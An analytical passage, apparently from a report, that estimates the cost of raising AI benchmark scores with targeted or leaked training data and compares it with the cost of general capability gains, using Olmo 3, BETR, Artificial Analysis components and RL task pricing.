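Under the assumptions above, ten unlike formats with no reuse would cost $50,000, or 11 times as much as the 50 benchmarks above. Their individual costs would also be much more likely to differ. The main examples from the six cases above cost about $21,800 in total for data and, where known, training. Software repair accounts for 89% of that total, so adding one more agent test can cost more than adding all the short-answer tests together.

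### Olmo 3's midtraining data

Olmo 3 is a useful real example because Ai2 published its data, its trials and many of its results. The base model first trained on about 6 trillion tokens, mostly web pages. Midtraining came next, on 100 billion tokens that the team had chosen to strengthen particular abilities, such as maths, code and answering questions. The team developed this mix as follows:

1. They chose an ability and made or collected a dataset for it.
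2. They trained a model on 5 billion tokens of the dataset and 5 billion tokens of web text, then compared it with a model trained on 10 billion tokens of web text. Some trials were smaller or used a different comparison.
3. They added promising datasets to a candidate mix and trained on all 100 billion tokens.
4. They gave the resulting model instruction training and tested it again.

They went through five rounds of full-sized trials. In the small trials, a dataset often helped one family of tests and harmed another. One such dataset consists of multiple-choice questions in seven formats, which GPT-4o mini made from Reddit discussions. Another combines program-checkable problems with tasks for practising reasoning skills, such as debugging. The comparison models trained only on web text.

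| Test | Web text | With Reddit questions | Web text | With reasoning data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 55.6 | 58.8 | 55.2 | 53.7 |
| Questions with written answers | 53.4 | 52.5 | 53.7 | 52.9 |
| GSM8K | 22.4 | 21.2 | 18.4 | 26.8 |
| MATH | 6.1 | 4.5 | 6.3 | 13.6 |
| HumanEval | 16.0 | 14.5 | 7.9 | 19.5 |

For maths alone, Ettinger and colleagues tested 25 sources in 80 small trials and kept five. One of their own datasets, TinyMATH, has 100 new problems for each of the MATH benchmark's 7,500 training problems, along with programs and conversations that explain the solutions. Training on it raised the MATH score by 13.2 points and the GSM8K score by 13.9. Unlike the gains in the table, these are measured against the model before the trial, so some of the improvement may have come from further training in general.

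TinyMATH's 1.14 billion tokens would cost about $2,300 at $2 per million, or roughly $170 per MATH point. The 80 trials cost much more, about $57,700 if each used 10 billion tokens, or $11,500 for each source that the team kept. Generating all 10.6 billion tokens of new synthetic maths data would cost about $21,300 at the same token price, and less on rented processors.

More than half of the new maths tokens replaced data that already existed. The public dataset SwallowMath had worked well, but it was made with Llama models, whose licence restricts the use of their output. The Olmo team therefore ran the same rewriting prompt with Qwen3 to make a new version of 5.6 billion tokens. At $2 per million tokens, this cost about $11,200. The new version also did slightly better, with gains of 18.5 points on MATH and 27.4 on GSM8K, compared with 16.0 and 24.5 for the original.

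A full-sized trial of 100 billion tokens costs about $7,200, so five rounds cost about $36,000. The average score rose from 49.7 to 53.1 between the first and last rounds. Maths improved the most, from 47.4 to 57.1, while code rose from 23.4 to 27.7 and multiple-choice science rose by only one point.

The team's suite has 43 tasks, which form 903 pairs. Instead of testing every pair for interference, the team collected 23,000 scores from 70 models and grouped tests that ranked the models similarly. After some adjustments by hand, this gave six groups, which form only 15 pairs.

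They then compared two deliberately unbalanced mixes with the final one. A mix without question-answering and instruction data scored 3.5 points higher than the final mix in maths and 4.4 points higher in code, but 7.8 points lower on multiple-choice questions outside science. A mix without maths, code or reasoning data scored 29.8 points lower in maths and gained almost nothing elsewhere. At the same price per trial, the two extra runs cost about $14,400. The results showed that combining the data was worthwhile, but that the data for each family of tests uses up part of a fixed training budget.

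### Tests that the developers didn't look at

Trials can show which data raises the scores in a suite, but not whether the gains carry over to other tests. To check this in *Tülu 3* (2024), Lambert and colleagues split their tests into a development set and an unseen set. They used the development set to choose data and training settings, and did not look at scores on the unseen set until they had finished. Both sets covered all the skills they wanted to improve except safety, which only the development set tested.

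An unseen test set costs little because the developer doesn't make any training data for it. But once the developer changes the training data in response to a score on that set, it becomes part of development, and the next project needs a new unseen set.

Olmo 3 followed a similar plan, with four tests that the team didn't run before release. Three of them correspond closely to a group of development tests. Comparing the 7-billion-parameter versions of Olmo 2 and Olmo 3 gives these gains in points:

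| Ability | Gain on development tests | Gain on held-out test | Inflation Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 13.0 | 7.5 | 5.5 |
| Code | 20.3 | 14.0 | 6.3 |
| Multiple-choice science | 1.8 | 4.2 | −2.4 |

More than half of the gains in maths and code also appeared on the held-out tests. These gains transferred much better than those from the rewritten mysteries, probably because the team aimed at groups of tests and used a wide range of data. But Olmo 3 differs from Olmo 2 in far more than its midtraining data, so these figures reflect the effect of the whole project.

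The held-out tests are imperfect too. The held-out maths test doesn't measure quite the same thing as the development maths tests. Gaperon 8B scored far below Olmo 3 on the development tests (16.9 against 54.7) but above it on the held-out test (34.1 against 23.7).

### Choosing text to match a suite

A developer can also target a suite without generating any text. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025), a paper from Apple, describes a method called BETR that compares 10 million web documents with training examples from the chosen benchmarks. A document scores high if it is among the closest matches for at least one example. The researchers then train a simple classifier to predict these scores for billions of other documents, and keep the top 10% of the text. BETR uses no teacher model, so it provides no evidence about the cost of generation, but it does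 show what happens when a developer targets several tests at once.

The researchers used two sets of benchmarks, Core with ten and Noncore with 39 others. They trained models with 7 billion parameters on 1.4 trillion tokens. The baseline, DCLM-Baseline, selects text for general quality.

| How the researchers chose the text | Average on Core | Average on Noncore |
|---|---|---|
| Similar to Core | 66.5 | 44.2 |
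| Similar to Noncore | 65.0 | 46.4 |
| General quality | 64.8 | 46.3 |

Targeting Core raised the Core average by 1.7 points over the baseline and lowered the Noncore average by 2.1, so the Inflation Score is 3.8. Targeting the 39 Noncore tests did not lower the Core average. In further experiments, the Core score hardly changed as the researchers increased the number of targeted Noncore tests from one to five, but rose steadily as they added more. A developer who targets enough varied tests may therefore produce a more broadly capable model, whether or not that was the aim.

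In smaller runs, the researchers trained a separate model for each of the ten Core benchmarks. These models averaged 65.0 on their own targets. One model trained on text chosen for all ten averaged 62.3, so sharing the training budget lowered the average by 2.7 points. The TriviaQA score fell the most, from 48.8 to 40.4, while most of the others fell by less than two points. None of the single-target models averaged more than 58.7 across all ten.

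Access to the test items made almost no difference. Choosing text that resembled the benchmarks' test sets gave an average of 62.4, compared with 62.3 for text that resembled their training sets. This fits the experiments with synthetic word problems, where data similar to the test items inflated scores about as much as the items themselves.

### Pricing a current suite

The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index combines nine components. In version 5.0.1, none of them is a multiple-choice test, and multi-step agent tasks carry most of the weight. The table groups by type the components that Artificial Analysis lists and gives an estimated cost of 1,000 usable examples for each. The estimates exclude staff time and training.

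| Type of task | Components | Weight | Cost of 1,000 usable examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short factual answers | AA-Omniscience | 15% | Under $1 |
| Hard questions that need long reasoning | HLE-Diamond, CritPt v2 | 20% | $400 to $1,600 each |
| Answers from long documents | GDP.pdf | 5% | $30 to $280 |
| Workflows across office software | AutomationBench-AA | 5% | About $490 |
| Long business projects | AA-Briefcase | 15% | $1,300 to $12,600 |
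| Command-line tasks | Terminal-Bench 4.0, Terminal-Bench-Science | 25% | $1,200 to $11,600 each |
| Changes to software projects | FrontierCode 2.0 | 15% | $350 to $8,300 |

Several of these estimates come from the cases above: exam questions for AA-Omniscience, tool-using conversations for AutomationBench-AA, command-line trajectories, and software tasks from SWE-smith to DeepSWE. The others need new assumptions:

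- For hard questions, the teacher writes 20,000 tokens of reasoning at $10 to $40 per million and is right half the time.
- For GDP.pdf, whose tasks average 46 pages, a page takes 600 tokens and one attempt in four meets every criterion.
- For AA-Briefcase, an attempt takes 100 turns, each adding 500 tokens, and half of the attempts succeed. The test allows up to 500 turns.
- For both GDP.pdf and AA-Briefcase, reading a million tokens costs $0.25 to $2.50.

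Together, the nine datasets would cost about $5,400 to $48,000. Agent tasks make up 60% of the index's weight but 85% to 93% of this cost. One engineer-week per component adds $36,000, and five full-sized trials like Olmo 3's add another $36,000, bringing the total to about $77,000 to $120,000. The trials would cost about four times as much for a model with 32 billion parameters, because Olmo 3's larger version trained at only 1,960 tokens per second per processor.

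The estimate for AA-Briefcase is probably too low. Each of its projects comes with thousands of files, such as emails, spreadsheets and interview transcripts, and the table doesn't include the cost of creating them. But a developer can copy much of the grading method, because Artificial Analysis names its judge models and publishes the prompt they use to check each criterion.

Nobody has published how many points such data would add to the index, and 1,000 examples may be too few for some components and more than others need. The gains could also be uneven, as AA-Omniscience shows. A third of its weight depends on how rarely a model gives false answers, so training a model to admit ignorance could raise that part without teaching it any facts. The other two thirds depend on accuracy across 3,000 questions, and a model can't learn the facts it lacks from the format.

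### Replaced and private components

These costs recur, because the suite keeps changing:

- Version 4.0 of the index removed MMLU-Pro, AIME 2025 and LiveCodeBench, according to VentureBeat.

- In August, Artificial Analysis (2026) moved to a newer version of a banking test and upgraded the models that grade answers.
- In September, Artificial Analysis upgraded Terminal-Bench to version 4.0 and added AutomationBench-AA.
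- By late November, DeepSWE, which had replaced SWE-Bench Pro only months before, was no longer among the nine components. IFBench was on a separate list of tests that don't count towards the index.

The cost of a replacement depends on how much the format has changed. Trajectories for an older Terminal-Bench should still be useful for version 4.0, since the agent still types commands and a program still checks the result. The change from SWE-Bench Pro to DeepSWE was larger, because DeepSWE involves writing much more new code. In the worked example, a replacement costs $1,000 if its format is familiar and $5,000 if it is unfamiliar. If a suite replaces four of its ten components in a year, two of each kind, the developer pays $12,000 that year, nearly a third of the original $38,000, before any new mixture trials.

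The developer doesn't have to repeat all the mixture trials. Chen, Murray and colleagues changed their data five times, ending with 64 kinds of data. After each change, they kept the proportions among the unaffected kinds and recalculated only the rest. This took 74% fewer small models than starting again and kept 95% of the benefit. This method works less well when the new data affects the same tests as the old data, which is likely if a new coding benchmark replaces an old one.

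Keeping a component private rules out training on its test items but doesn't hide its format. Artificial Analysis runs AutomationBench-AA on 657 private tasks, but the benchmark's code is public, so a developer can write new tasks for the same simulated office software. Artificial Analysis' *AI Model Evaluations* also describes AA-Briefcase as private, but the company has published a smaller example dataset and the software that runs the agent. Generating training data for either test would cost about the same as if its items were public.

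Testing the data is harder when the test is private, because the developer can't run it after every trial. The developer has to build an imitation and hope that scores on the two rise together. If the format were also secret, the developer would have to guess it, and preparing for three plausible formats would cost up to three times as much as preparing for one.

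## What general capability gains cost by comparison

A developer could instead spend the money for targeted data on improving the model in general. A general gain is one that also appears on tests nobody targeted. The Inflation Score uses one held-out test to detect it, but an estimate based on what scores on many tests have in common is more reliable.

### One number behind many scores

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, collected 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They assumed that each model m has a single capability, C, and that each benchmark b has a difficulty, D, and a slope, α. They then fitted this equation to all the scores at once:

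score(m, b) = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b))

The function σ turns any number into a score between 0 and 1, and gives 0.5 when capability equals difficulty. The slope sets how quickly the score rises with capability. The scale has no natural zero or unit, so the researchers set the difficulty of one benchmark, WinoGrande, to 0 and its slope to 1. On this scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60, GPT-4.5 2.09 and GPT-5 2.65. The best models improved by about 0.55 units a year.

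Take two invented benchmarks, both with a slope of 2. The table shows what a model would score on each, in percent.

| | Easier test (D = 2) | Harder test (D = 3) |
|---|---|---|
| At GPT-4's capability, C = 1.60 | 31.0 | 5.7 |
| After a general gain to GPT-5's, C = 2.65 | 78.6 | 33.2 |
| After training that only helps on the easier test | 78.6 | 5.7 |

The general gain adds 47.6 points on the easier test and 27.5 on the harder one. If the harder test were the held-out set, the Inflation Score would be 20, about as high as for the rewritten murder mysteries, even though nobody targeted either test. The fitted equation avoids this false alarm because it accounts for each test's difficulty.

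In this framework, a targeted gain appears as a residual, the difference between a model's actual score and the one the equation predicts. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which tests image understanding, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. Ho and colleagues call this weak evidence that the companies optimise for different things. A residual can't show whether a company trained for the benchmark or for coding in general.

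Targeting a benchmark also raises the estimate of the common factor, C. Suppose a suite has ten benchmarks like the easier one, and a developer raises a single score from 31.0% to 78.6%. With the slopes and difficulties held fixed, the best estimate of C rises from 1.60 to 1.71, about a tenth of the way to GPT-5's. If the developer did the same for all ten, the result would look exactly like a general gain. A fair estimate of C would use only benchmarks the developer didn't target, but outsiders seldom know which those are.

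Ho and colleagues acknowledge that one number can't fully describe a model. Their collection of benchmarks probably leans towards maths and reasoning, and splitting one benchmark into two would double its weight. Still, the equation predicts scores fairly well, explaining an average of 71% of the variation on benchmarks with more than 25 scores.

The same work gives a rough estimate of how much computation it takes to raise capability. Within three families of Llama models, each trained with one recipe, C rose by about 0.168 each time training computation grew by a factor of e (about 2.7). Raising C by x through computation alone therefore takes exp(x/0.168) times as much computation. A full year of frontier progress, 0.55 units, would take about 26 times as much.

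Because methods improve, the computation needed for a given capability falls by a factor of about six each year. This estimate is very uncertain because the factor ranges from 1 to 50 depending on the model family.

### What developers pay for training tasks

Computation is only part of the cost of general capability gains. Developers now get much of their improvement from reinforcement learning (RL), which needs tasks for the model to practise on. An RL environment is the software in which the model acts, such as a copy of a website. A task consists of an environment, an instruction and a verifier.

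For an Epoch AI newsletter in January 2026, Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at companies that build environments or train models. Several agreed that a task usually costs $200 to $2,000. A very complex software task can cost $20,000, but this is rare. Exclusive deals cost four to five times as much as deals that let the seller supply other developers.

According to Kourabi and Patel (2026), in *RL Environments and RL for Science*, website replicas cost about $20,000 each, and OpenAI has bought hundreds of them. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees put a high-quality replica of a complex product like Slack at around $300,000. The 29 synthetic websites that Wu and colleagues generated cost less than $4 each in model fees. Testing probably accounts for part of the difference, since a researcher at one AI company complained that many quickly generated replicas are too buggy to be useful.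 A developer buys a replica once and reuses it for later models.

Making training tasks costs little compared with computing. Barber and Denain cite a projection that OpenAI would spend about $19 billion on computing for research and development in 2026, roughly double the 2025 figure. Ten thousand tasks at $2,000 each would cost $20 million, about a thousandth of the 2026 projection.

Tasks written by models are much cheaper than bought ones. *AutoDataBench* (September 2026) had AI agents write training tasks. Each usable task cost between $4.81 and $27.69, depending on the agent, including the cost of rejected tasks. When one agent had 180 minutes per session, it spent 3.4 times as much and produced about three times as many usable tasks, so the cost per task hardly changed.

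For computer use, *CUA-Gym* (2026) reports a cost of about $0.11 per verified task, or roughly $3,400 for 32,112 tasks. This covers the model fees for writing and checking the tasks, but not the cost of the student model's attempts during training.

Researchers' own AI use also adds to staff costs. ITPro's *OpenAI says some researchers are blowing through $7,000 in AI tokens* reports average use of around $600 per researcher per day, with the heaviest users above $7,000. At the $100 an hour assumed earlier, an eight-hour day costs $800, so AI use at OpenAI's average would raise the cost of staff time by three quarters. The figure is changing quickly. Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* values this usage at customer prices, which are probably higher than OpenAI's own costs.

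### Mechanize's calculation

In August 2025, the company Mechanize argued that developers should pay much more for each task. Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, calculated what it costs to train on one:

1. An attempt at a typical frontier training task took about 100,000 tokens. Attempts were getting five times longer each year, so a year later one would take 500,000.
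2. xAI charged $15 per million output tokens for Grok 4, so an attempt would cost $7.50. The price matters even to a company training its own model, because it could sell the same processor time to customers.
3. Training makes 64 attempts at each task, as it did for DeepSeek-R1. This gives 500,000 × $15 × 64 ÷ 1,000,000 = $480 per task per run.
4. Developers use a task in about five runs, which brings the total to $2,400.

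RL needs many attempts at each task because it learns by comparing them. If a model makes 64 attempts at a task and they all succeed or all fail, it learns nothing from that task.

At the 100,000 tokens typical in August 2025, five runs cost $480 in total. Mechanize therefore argued that spending much less than about $500 on a task was already inefficient. It expected developers to pay "a few thousand dollars per task" for their flagship models within about a year.

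In this argument, good tasks and computing are complements. If training on a task costs $2,400, replacing a $100 task with a $1,000 one raises the total from $2,500 to $3,400, which is worthwhile if the model learns at least 36% more. But if training costs only $100, the same upgrade raises the total from $200 to $1,100, and the model would have to learn at least 5.5 times as much.

One RL pass over 50,000 tasks would cost $24 million at $480 per task. The table compares this with the cost of obtaining the tasks.

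| Source of the tasks | Cost of 50,000 tasks | Compared with the RL pass |
|---|---|---|
| Bugs inserted into working code (SWE-smith) | About $1,360 | 0.006% |
| Computer-use tasks written by a model (CUA-Gym) | $5,500 | 0.02% |
| Tasks written by an agent (AutoDataBench) | $240,000 to $1.4 million | 1% to 6% |
| Tasks bought at $200 to $2,000 each | $10 million to $100 million | 42% to 417% |

Generating tasks automatically is therefore a trivial part of the total cost. The comparison assumes that attempts at all these tasks are equally long, so it overstates the cost of training on simple ones.

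### Reasons to doubt the $480

Mechanize builds and sells such tasks, so it has an interest in persuading customers to pay more for them. But it published all its assumptions, so anyone can substitute their own.

The $15 price needs updating. *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026) lists $10 per million output tokens for GPT-6 Sol, which would lower the $480 to $320. GPT-6 Luna's price of $0.50 would lower it to $16. Mechanize also applied the output price to the whole transcript, although an agent reads some of that text rather than writing it. GPT-6 Sol's price for reading is $2 per million tokens. If the agent reads four fifths of the 500,000 tokens and writes the rest, 64 attempts cost about $115, excluding the cost of rereading.

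Very long tasks cost more than Mechanize assumed. In *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2026), the average attempt at a command-line task took 94 minutes and cost $48.40 at list prices. At that rate, 64 attempts would cost about $3,100. These attempts were for evaluation, but training on tasks of the same length would use a similar number of tokens.

Every model in that test also spent at least 83% of its budget on tasks it never solved. In RL, that money would be wasted, so Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts. One also suggested dropping a task once the model succeeds about 70% of the time.

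On the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research, ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up*, estimated that a long attempt costs only $0.10 to $1. In the comments, a reader called jsd pointed him to Mechanize's $7.50. He replied that Mechanize probably overstated what developers would spend on the average environment by a factor of ten or more, and gave three reasons:

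- Companies also train on many smaller tasks, often with less reasoning per attempt.
- API prices include a mark-up over the companies' own computing costs, which could easily be a factor of three.
- Spending on environments is hard to increase quickly, so he expected it to be about a tenth of spending on RL computing instead of roughly equal to it.

He found high prices more plausible for some high-quality environments than for the typical one. If a task is attempted 320 times over its lifetime, his range works out to $32 to $320 in computing, compared with Mechanize's $2,400.

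Mechanize's forecast came due in August 2026. The January interviews, five months after the forecast was made, offer an early check. The usual price was then at most $2,000, so "a few thousand dollars" was too high for most purchased tasks but not for the most complex ones. The low end of the usual price range, a few hundred dollars, fits ryan_greenblatt's expectation better.

The average cost over a whole training run is probably lower still, because developers also use tasks they didn't buy. For example, Kourabi and Patel report that DeepSeek trained V3.2 on 24,667 coding tasks extracted from GitHub. They expect the leading companies to automate this work too. Prices could have risen between January and August, so this conclusion about the forecast is provisional.

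### Leaked test items and 1.2 million clean examples

*On the Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) compares a small dataset aimed at six benchmarks with a large, broad one. The researchers trained all the student models from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, using supervised fine-tuning on worked answers from stronger models. The small dataset combined 10,000 clean examples with three copies of every item in the six benchmarks, for a total of 13,735 examples. Five of the benchmarks test maths, and the sixth, GPQA Diamond, covers graduate-level science.

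| Benchmark | Before training | 15,000 clean examples | 13,735 examples with leaked items | 1.2 million clean examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OlympiadBench | 36.5 | 50.8 | 58.5 | 63.7 |
| GPQA Diamond | 32.2 | 41.7 | 59.1 | 50.9 |
| AIME 2025 | 2.5 | 21.7 | 40.0 | 60.0 |
| AIME 2024 | 10.8 | 29.2 | 40.0 | 62.5 |
| Minerva Math | 28.6 | 34.0 | 44.5 | 37.5 |
| AMC 2023 | 52.5 | 77.5 | 77.5 | 92.5 |
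| Average | 27.2 | 42.5 | 53.3 | 61.2 |

Training on the leaked items raised the average score 10.8 points above training on a clean dataset of similar size. A much larger clean dataset raised the average further, but used 87 times as many examples. On GPQA Diamond and Minerva Math, even 1.2 million clean examples didn't match the leaked items.

Suppose each worked answer takes 10,000 tokens at $2 per million. The small dataset then costs $275 and the large one $24,000. Five passes of training, at the speed and price used for Olmo 3's 7-billion-parameter model, add about $50 and $4,300. In total, each point gained over the starting model costs about $12 with leaked items and $830 with clean data.

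Including the cost of discarded answers would narrow this gap. In the paper's other experiments, the researchers sampled 64 answers to each benchmark question and kept a correct one if there was one. Doing the same here would add about $1,600 and raise the cost with leaked items to $73 per point. Clean data would also cost more if its makers discarded many answers.

This is test-set leakage, so it shows how much less data a developer needs when the training set contains the test. It doesn't measure what a developer could gain by knowing only the format. Thankaraj and colleagues found that training on synthetic data close to a benchmark can inflate scores as much as training on the test set, but nobody has shown this for these six benchmarks.

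The clean data is also a biased comparison, because it consists of reasoning problems, which suit these tests much better than a random sample of text would. Wang and colleagues removed examples that shared a run of 13 words with a test item, but reworded duplicates could have remained.

The students didn't just memorise the answers. A student trained on each AIME problem and its solution 15 times (three copies over five passes) but still got only 40% of the problems right. Long worked answers are hard to recite exactly, so the gain on these problems may include some real learning about how to solve them.

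Another of the paper's experiments gives weak evidence about how much of the gain carried over to unseen items. Training on 10,000 clean examples alone gave an average score of 38.4%. Adding three copies of half the test items raised it to 47.2%, and adding all of them raised it to 53.3%. Half the items produced 8.8 of the 14.9 points, or 59% of the gain. If a student improved only on the items it had seen, half the items should produce about half the gain. The small excess could come from transfer to unseen items, but it could also be chance, since three of the benchmarks have only 30 or 40 problems.

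Wang and colleagues found stronger signs of generalisation in models that could already reason well. After final training on half of the items, these models' confidence in their answers rose about as much on the unseen half as on the half they had trained on. Higher confidence doesn't prove higher accuracy, but a similar rise on both halves defeats detectors that look for unusual confidence on leaked items. A leading detector averaged 58.7%, where guessing gives 50%.

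Supervised fine-tuning is only part of the cost of a strong reasoning model. Wang and colleagues mention that RL for such models typically takes thousands of steps and more than 16,000 processor-hours. 16,000 hours would cost $32,000 at the $2 per hour assumed earlier, or about $227,000 at the $14.21 that *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* uses for newer, faster processors.

### When practice builds real ability

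Comparing targeted with general spending assumes that they buy different things. But a model trained to repair thousands of bugs may gain real programming ability, even though the developer's aim was a higher benchmark score.

Recent progress gives this objection some support. Kourabi and Patel say that OpenAI built o1, o3 and GPT-5 on the same base model, GPT-4o, and that 18 months of improvement came from later training, especially RL. On the capability scale used by Ho and colleagues, GPT-4o scores 1.77 and GPT-5 scores 2.65. If Kourabi and Patel are right about the base model, training on large collections of specific tasks produced a general gain equal to more than a year and a half of frontier progress. The companies don't publish their task lists, so outsiders can't tell how many of the tasks resembled the benchmarks behind these estimates.

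People who sell training tasks are more cautious. Chetan Rane, who runs Scale AI's work on RL environments, told Kantrowitz (2026), in *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says*, that some generalisation happens but has "fundamental limitations", though his company benefits if every new activity needs its own environments. One founder told Barber and Denain that maths tasks are easy to make but transfer less well to other abilities. That founder also sells environments, but the comment fits the mixed results for word problems.

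The experiments in earlier sections show how much the relative cost of general capability gains varies. Dividing the gain on the targeted test by the gain on a related test gives the number of targeted points gained per point of transfer. Both gains came from the same spending, so this ratio is also the cost of a transferred point relative to a targeted one.

| Training data | Gain on targeted test | Gain on related test | Ratio |
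|---|---|---|---|
| Broad instruction data, tested on IFEval and IFBench | 11.1 | 19.1 | 0.6 |
| Rewritten MBPP tasks, untrained half and HumanEval | 7.2 | 11.7 | 0.6 |
| Command-line tasks, tested on Terminal-Bench 2.0 and AutomationBench | 14.2 | 11.7 | 1.2 |
| Rewritten murder mysteries, untrained half and TrueDetective | 21.9 | 1.5 | 14.6 |

For DeepSeek's multiple-choice data, the ratio would be infinite, because the TriviaQA score didn't change. The ratios have the same problem as the Inflation Score with tests of unequal difficulty, so small differences between them mean little. But difficulty alone can't explain a range from 0.6 to infinity. The objection is right for some data and wrong for other data.

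### Several prices for the same gain

Even without any transfer, the cost ratio depends on how one prices the general gain. In the invented suite above, targeting one of ten benchmarks raised the estimate of C by about 0.11. Suppose the data and training cost $20,000, slightly more than the estimated cost of the SWE-smith attempts. Based on the Llama figures, a real improvement of that size would take 1.9 times the original training computation. The table also shows its cost as a share of OpenAI's research computing, assuming that $19 billion buys 0.55 units.

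| How the developer raises C by 0.11 | Cost | Multiple of $20,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Targets one benchmark out of ten | $20,000 | 1 |
| Uses more computation, where the original training cost $1 million | $0.9 million | 45 |
| Uses more computation, where the original training cost $100 million | $90 million | 4,500 |
| Pays a proportional share of OpenAI's research computing | $3.7 billion | 185,000 |

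The last figure includes failed experiments, unreleased models and work on products that the 38 benchmarks don't test. The middle rows exclude all research and assume that the developer already has a good training recipe. The two approaches measure different things, as the average and marginal costs of a word problem do, and neither is wrong.

The general gains should also raise scores on all ten tests and on tests that don't exist yet, while the targeted gain loses its value when the suite drops that benchmark. The costs alone don't determine the relative value of these benefits.

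A smaller developer can get a general gain for much less by training its model on a stronger model's outputs. The 1.2 million clean examples cost about $28,000 by the estimate above and raised the average by 34 points, but that figure excludes what another company had already paid to develop the teacher. Counting only the student's costs therefore understates the cost of general ability, though charging the teacher's full cost to one student would greatly overstate it.

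The ratio would also need a date because both costs change over time. If the computation needed for a given capability falls sixfold in a year, an improvement that costs $90 million now would cost $15 million a year later. Targeted data also gets cheaper, but not at the same rate, as the rapid price cuts for OpenAI's Luna models show.
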